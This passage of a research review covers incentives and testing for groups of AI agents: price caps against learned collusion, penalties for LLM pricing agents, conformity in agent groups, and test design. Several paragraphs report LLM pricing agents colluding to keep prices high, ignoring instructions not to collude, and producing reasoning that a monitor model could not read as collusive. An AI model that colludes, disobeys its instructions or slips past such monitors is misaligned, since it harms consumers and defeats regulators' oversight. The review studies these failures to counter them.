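If the platform knew the sellers' cost, it could set the cap just above it. Brero and colleagues prove that, in the only equilibrium that holds at every stage of the game, every seller then charges no more than the cap, and consumers get almost the greatest possible benefit. But if the cost rises above the cap, no seller can make a profit while on display, and the market shuts down.

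The search for better rules used the two-phase training described earlier. Two simulated sellers used Q-learning for 50,000 steps under a candidate rule, and the platform then scored the rule by the benefit to consumers over 30 more steps. The trained rules brought prices down to the lowest available level above cost while keeping both sellers on display. They clearly beat two earlier hand-written rules from Justin Johnson and colleagues, which displayed only one seller at a time.

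The platform did about as well when the training algorithm couldn't see the sellers' tables. Brero and colleagues call this learning "in the wild", but a training run of 50 million steps involves about 1,000 rule changes, which is too many for a real platform.

The rules were also fragile. When sellers' costs were higher than in training, a fixed cap gave consumers no benefit. A cap that responded to posted prices worked much better, provided training had included random prices.

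In the 2026 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the platform cannot see the sellers' costs. Both sellers have the same cost, either 1.0 or 1.5, and the platform needs one rule that works in either case. The table shows the benefit to consumers.

| Rule | Cost 1.0 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed cap, 1.55 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
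| Trained rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Trained rules, median run | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

The hand-written rule sets the cap at the lower of the two posted prices, but never below 1.31 or above 1.55. A seller that undercuts its rival therefore wins all the sales until prices reach 1.31, where the platform displays both sellers. If the cost is 1.0, both sellers charging 1.31 is an equilibrium, because a seller that cuts its price further loses more from the lower margin than it gains from extra sales, and one that raises its price disappears from the display. If the cost is 1.5, the lowest profitable price available is 1.55. The rule adjusts to the cost without the platform having to know what the cost is.

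Training beat the fixed cap by 8.4% on average but did worse than the hand-written rule because five of the 25 runs went badly. Here too, it helps to train several rules and keep the best.

Success against Q-learners may not carry over to other sellers, because Q-learners' high prices are easy to disrupt. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's best response to its partner's fixed strategy and found that it would raise profits by 17.5% on average. The sellers could profit from undercutting each other but haven't learned to do it well. Economists had thought that the threat of punishment deterred them. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs and switched off learning, the price premium fell by 80%. A display rule may only need to help such sellers learn that undercutting is profitable. Sellers that do deter one another could be much harder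 to steer.

### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 also kept prices high when told only to maximise long-run profit.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested remedies for collusion on agents using DeepSeek-V3.1. With one of the two prompts, which told the agents to avoid anything that undermined profitability, prices were 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning about a regulator reduced this to 24%, and a hidden financial penalty reduced it to 8%. Adding a third seller that priced at random pushed prices below the competitive level for a three-seller market.

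Garra's penalty grows with past overcharging and with the regulator's suspicion, which starts to rise once average prices stay more than 20% of the way to the monopoly level. The agents never see the formula, only their reduced profits. In the long run, the penalty would cut the profit of two sellers at the monopoly price from 34 to about 17 each per round, less than the 22 each would earn at the competitive price.

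So the penalty seems to have worked here without a note, unlike in the market with false product claims. One likely reason is that the pricing agents had an easier problem. They adjusted a single number over 300 rounds and could see up to 100 past rounds of prices and profits, whereas the merchants had six rounds to work out which of several claims had hurt them. But Garra ran each condition only seven times with a single model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

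The penalty also leaves some collusion profitable. Under its formula, two sellers that coordinated perfectly would raise prices about 40% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price and earn about 27 each, more than they would by competing. The agents' prices stayed well below that level, which suggests that the penalty worked partly because the agents didn't find the most profitable way to collude under it. The regulator must also know the competitive and monopoly prices, which it can't calculate without knowing sellers' costs and customers' demand.

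Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested a public system of penalties in *Institutional AI* (2026). Their agents chose quantities of two products and could collude by each taking over one. A program monitored the market data and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The penalties reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban reduced it only to 44%.

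As with the reflection note, it isn't clear how much of this the penalties caused. In every round, the agents' prompts also included their current status, the penalties they faced and advice on how to recover. Some of the program's triggers used the same kinds of market measurements the researchers used to define collusion, so agents that learned to stay below the triggers would have looked competitive.

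Instructions also failed in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where agents based on DeepSeek-R1 kept prices high even when told not to collude. Reading the agents' reasoning may not help a regulator either. When the researchers steered it towards extreme collusion or strong competition, another language model couldn't detect the difference from the text. The paper therefore argues that reasoning agents should have to pass behavioural tests before making market decisions.

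Platforms can also make collusion harder without penalties. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The premium fell to 7% when one agent had less access to its rival's past prices. It rose to 36% with three sellers but fell to 3% with five. A platform controls how much price history it shares, so it could try restricting that before it tries fines.

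Regulators can also look for evidence of collusion in a seller's past prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops an audit based on calibrated regret, which measures how much more a seller could have earned by better using the information its own pricing decisions reveal. In Garra's market, a seller whose rival charges the monopoly price of 1.93 earns about 34 by matching it, but would earn about 41 in that round by charging 1.66. A seller that repeatedly passes up such gains accumulates high regret, which an auditor can detect without seeing the pricing program. The auditor has to allow for the seller's costs, because the same high price could be the best choice for a seller with high costs.

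## Testing a group of agents before relying on an incentive

A platform can test an agent on its own and still be wrong about how a group of the same agents will respond to an incentive. In the retry example, the outcomes where both agents wait and where both retry are still equilibria at a fee of 0.5. The fee would appear to work in a test with a scripted partner that always waits, but two agents that start out retrying would keep retrying.

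### How agents influence one another

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly nine language models follow a majority. They told an agent which of two opinions each other member of its group held, then asked it to choose one. Let $m$ run from $-1$, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The probability that the agent chose the first was close to

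$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr\},$$

where $h$ is the agent's own bias towards the first opinion and $\beta$ sets how sharply it responds.

Suppose $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. A large group of such agents settles where $m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$, which has two stable solutions. If the group starts evenly divided, about 99% end up with the first opinion. If nearly all the agents start with the second, about 94% stay with it, even though each agent is biased against it. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the 100 pairs of opinions had values of $\beta$ and $h$ that allow a group to keep the opinion its agents are biased against.

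Models that behave alike individually can also settle on different choices in groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same word. Four models had nearly the same individual preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

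Groups can still be predictable if the researcher measures a single agent in the right situations. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 accounts that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Predictions of how far posts would spread were quite accurate when the measurements covered both the number of contacts who had shared and the total number of contacts, but were often badly wrong when they used only the fraction who had shared.

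This took about two million queries per post, for a small model without memory. *Physics of Agents* (2026) needed less detail, because it fitted a formula for social pressure using data from some groups and then used it to predict others, including groups with different communication networks. Neither study involved payments. To predict a group's response to payments this way, a platform would have to measure how an agent responds to each payment under each pattern of behaviour by the others, so testing the group directly may be easier.

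### Twenty agents and two rewards

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, did this with 20 agents run on Claude Opus 4.8. In each round, every agent chooses one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position $k$ pays

$$g\,(12-|k-12|),$$

which rises from nothing at position 0 to a peak of $12g$ at position 12. The designer wants the agents at position 0 and pays a bonus $c$ there. Agents also gain 1 for sharing a position with neighbours.

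Each agent's prompt lists what every position pays and where the agent's neighbours are. Each agent sees the positions under its own random labels, so a shared preference for a label can't bring the group together. A run lasts 18 rounds, and the first six don't count.

Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment. The main prediction was that the agents' average distance from the target would be proportional to $Vg/c$, where $V$ is the variance of their positions. For a given variance, doubling the bonus would halve the distance. The prediction applies only if the agents stay spread out, so Qian required $V$ to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value under random scatter.

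Qian combined three values of $g$ with three bonuses and ran each of the nine settings with eight random seeds. The table shows the agents' average position.

| | Peak reward 3 | Peak reward 8.4 | Peak reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Bonus 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Bonus 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

In the three settings where the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents were exactly on target in every measured round of all eight runs of each. In the other six settings, most groups gathered at the peak or a few positions away. The agents bunched together in all 72 runs, with a median variance of 0 and a maximum of 4.85, so the conditions for testing the prediction never arose. Under the published rules, this meant the experiment couldn't answer the question.

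When the bonus was 67% to 75% of the peak reward, the averages of 10.2, 10.6 and 10.6 are misleading, because each combines seven groups that ended far from the target with one that ended almost on it. The group that ended near the target was the one with the sixth seed every time.

Qian suggests that random variation in the model's early answers can decide where a group ends up, but the individual results look more systematic. In the same three settings, the fourth seed ended at exactly 12.00 each time, and the fifth at 14.9, 14.6 and 14.6. The model's answers varied randomly from run to run, so the cause is more likely something the seed fixed, such as the starting positions or the labels. If so, the three exceptions are repeat observations of one unusual start.

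### Where the threshold lies

The payoffs suggest that agents should switch to the target when $c$ passes $12g$. The results fit this threshold but don't locate it precisely, because none of the nine settings had a bonus between 75% and 200% of the peak reward.

A follow-up started from a bonus of 6 and a peak of 8.4. When Qian raised the bonus by 0.5, all eight groups ended near the peak. When Qian instead cut $g$ by 0.5, all eight moved to the target. Qian labels the comparison exploratory, and it doesn't show that cutting a competing reward works better than raising a bonus, because the cut to $g$ lowered the peak reward by 6 while the bonus rose by only 0.5. A bonus of 12 would also have crossed the expected threshold.

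The gain from sharing a position turns the threshold into a range. If an agent can collect this gain from $n$ neighbours, a group at the peak has no reason to leave until $c$ exceeds $12g+n$, and a group at the target has no reason to leave until $c$ falls below $12g-n$. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the group starts.

Qian uses the same gain to explain why some groups settled at positions such as 14. With $g=2$, an agent there would earn 4 more at the peak, so the gain explains this only if the agent collects it from several neighbours at once. The alternative is that the agents weren't maximising their payoffs.

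These results come from one author, one model and a highly simplified game. All 20 agents also had the same payoffs, which makes a sudden switch more likely. Suppose different owners' agents had peak rewards spread evenly between 4 and 12, with no gain from sharing a position. Each extra unit of bonus in that range would sway another eighth of the agents, and the average would change smoothly. A platform with varied customers might see a more gradual response than Qian did.

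### Estimating a response that jumps

The least-squares method of Vasileiou and colleagues assumes a single, smooth response to each set of charges. Under this assumption, a small change in the charges always shifts an agent's behaviour by an amount between two fixed multiples of the change, unless the agent is at the limit of its range. By contrast, Qian's groups barely moved over wide ranges of the bonus and then moved 12 positions at once.

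Small changes in the bonus can be very misleading. With a peak reward of 8.4, the average position was 11.9 at a bonus of 2 and 10.6 at a bonus of 6. A leader that drew a straight line through these points would conclude that it needed a bonus of about 37 to reach the target, although 18 was enough. If it compared bonuses of 6 and 6.5, it would see the average rise from 10.6 to 12.1 and conclude that larger bonuses drive agents away. The only real difference between those two bonuses was that the sixth seed's group no longer went to the target at 6.5.

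More data near the same bonus would remove the noise but would not show how much larger the bonus must be, because a group that stays at the peak shows only that the bonus is too small. The leader can still find the threshold by binary search if it tests each bonus on fresh groups. If the search starts with the range from 6.5 to 18, testing four more bonuses would narrow it to a width of about 0.7. Each bonus needs several runs, because the result of a single run near the threshold can be misleading.

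### Decide what counts as failure

Suppose the platform in the retry example wants to test a fee on simulated customers before charging real ones. It should first write down what result would make it abandon the fee. For example, it might count a run as a failure if more than 10% of the agents are still retrying after 20 rounds, and abandon the fee if the failure rate could be above 5%.

The second number determines how many runs the platform needs. If eight runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. At the average cost per model call in Qian's study, a run with 20 agents and 18 rounds costs a little over a dollar, so 59 runs would cost about $67.

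The plan should also cover tests that go wrong. In a separate market experiment, Qian's program could at first read only 36% of the agents' bets, because many agents ran out of tokens before stating one. Default bets replaced the missing ones and produced most of the apparent results. Qian's preset checks caught the problem. But the rule for comparing a higher bonus with a lower $g$ turned out to be unusable, because it measured noise only in settings where agents stayed spread out, and they didn't stay spread out in any setting.

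Setting the criteria in advance keeps the platform from explaining away a bad result. But it doesn't make the test realistic, and the 5% limit applies only to groups like the simulated ones.

### Check that the agents respond at all

Before the main experiment, Qian offered each reward on its own to groups of 12 agents. With only the bonus, all four groups went to position 0, and with only the other reward, all four went to position 12 or 13. This check and a short test of whether agents could use information they received cost $8.76 together. They would have prevented an earlier attempt with a much smaller model, whose agents stayed scattered at random in all nine settings.

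Agents that behave well under an incentive might have behaved well without it, so their good behaviour isn't enough evidence that they responded to it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and ten rounds to put 120 into a shared pool. If the group fell short, the agents lost whatever they had kept, with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. Four of the five models tested contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only leave them with less.

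When the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. A platform that tested the other models only at high risk could wrongly conclude that the risk made them cooperate. The platform should therefore also run one test with no incentive and another where the desired behaviour clearly costs the agent money.

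The check shows whether agents respond to payoffs under the prompts used in the test, but their owners may write very different prompts. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four small open models play industrialists, officials, activists and citizens. In scenarios where polluting had the highest payoff, agents given a role description almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they also had the full payoff table. Given the table but no role description, the two Qwen models reached it 65% to 90% of the time, but Llama and Mistral didn't. The platform can't see its customers' prompts, so it should try several plausible ones, including some that never mention costs.

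### Sweep the payment up and down

The retry game predicts that a fee slightly above 1 will remove the bad equilibrium. The platform might test fees of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5, then add more between any two where behaviour changes. It should also raise the fee step by step with the same group and then lower it again, because the group may change its behaviour at a different fee on the way down.

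De Marzo and colleagues found such a difference by adding agents that never changed their opinion. As they gradually changed the number and side of these agents, the group kept its majority opinion until it suddenly switched. When they reversed the changes, it switched back at a different point. They didn't use payments, but a payment might act like extra bias in their formula. If so, with $\beta=2$, a group stuck on the second opinion would switch once its total bias towards the first exceeded about 0.27, and stay switched until the bias fell below about $-0.27$. A leader could then move the group with a large payment and reduce or even stop the payment without the group switching back.

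The order of prices can matter for agents that remember them. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 50 GPT-5 agents predict how many would join an activity that becomes more valuable as more take part. With the longest memory and strong network effects, their predictions were typically off by about 5 participants when prices rose or fell steadily, but by about 14 when prices swung up and down by shrinking amounts. The platform should therefore also test each fee on fresh groups, to separate its effect from that of past fees. Neither test finds the threshold for real customers whose agents gain more from retrying than the simulated agents do.

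### Vary the starting points and the size of the group

To test a fee meant to end a surge of retries, the platform should, most importantly, start a group with every agent retrying. It should also start groups with every agent waiting and with an even mix of the two. Using new seeds in each setting gives more independent evidence, but reusing the same seeds makes the settings easier to compare. Qian reused seeds, which revealed the unusual behaviour under the sixth.

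A small group of agents can behave differently from a large one. Flint and colleagues found that chance often decides which word a small group adopts, while large groups of the same agents almost always adopt the same word. The size at which chance stops mattering ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with 20 agents might therefore suggest that a fee works half the time when it would always fail with 2,000.

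Large tests can be run without calling a model for every decision. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write strategies for shared-resource games as short programs, then ran the programs in groups of up to 256. One of their motivating examples is many users' assistants sharing a service's request limit. In a further simulation, users copied the model and the general instruction (selfish or collective) of those who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and most of the benefit of cooperation disappeared.

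A platform could add its fee to such a simulation and see whether the fee prevents the decline. But the simulation tests plans that models write in advance, and an agent that decides at each step may act differently.

### Mix the models

In Huynh and colleagues' game, six agents that each contribute 2 units per round reach the target of 120 exactly. If one contributes nothing in the last round, the pool stops at 118. At a 90% risk of loss, each of the others can then expect to keep 2 units on average instead of 20. Last-round shortfalls like this often made mixed groups fail, although groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach the target. Tests that use only copies of one model can miss this weakness.

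*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) found that how a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how easily another agent will sway it. Gemma 27B, for example, labelled 99.95% of a set of sarcastic and literal statements the same way every time, but was the model most likely to give in when another agent disagreed. When the other agent ran on a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was harder to sway and Llama 70B was easier.

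Testing every mixture of agents soon requires many games. Huynh and colleagues needed 1,500 to cover pairs of five models at three levels of risk. A platform can start with the models it believes most of its customers use and add a few agents that ignore the fee. These tests can reveal a mixture that fails, but they can't rule out failures in untested mixtures.

### Test again after updates

None of these experiments compares the same group before and after a model update. But models respond so differently from one another that a platform can't assume the old result still holds. It should repeat the whole test when a widely used model changes, especially at fees near the threshold, where a small change in the agents matters most. Customers may switch models or rewrite prompts without telling the platform, so it should also repeat a few tests on a fixed schedule.

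Repeated tests still use simulated customers. To learn how real customers respond, the platform has to introduce the fee gradually and compare those who face it with those who don't. It should randomly assign whole servers, rather than individual customers, to each group. If only half the agents on a server pay for retries, the others may keep it overloaded, and the fee will look useless even though it might have worked if every agent had faced it.
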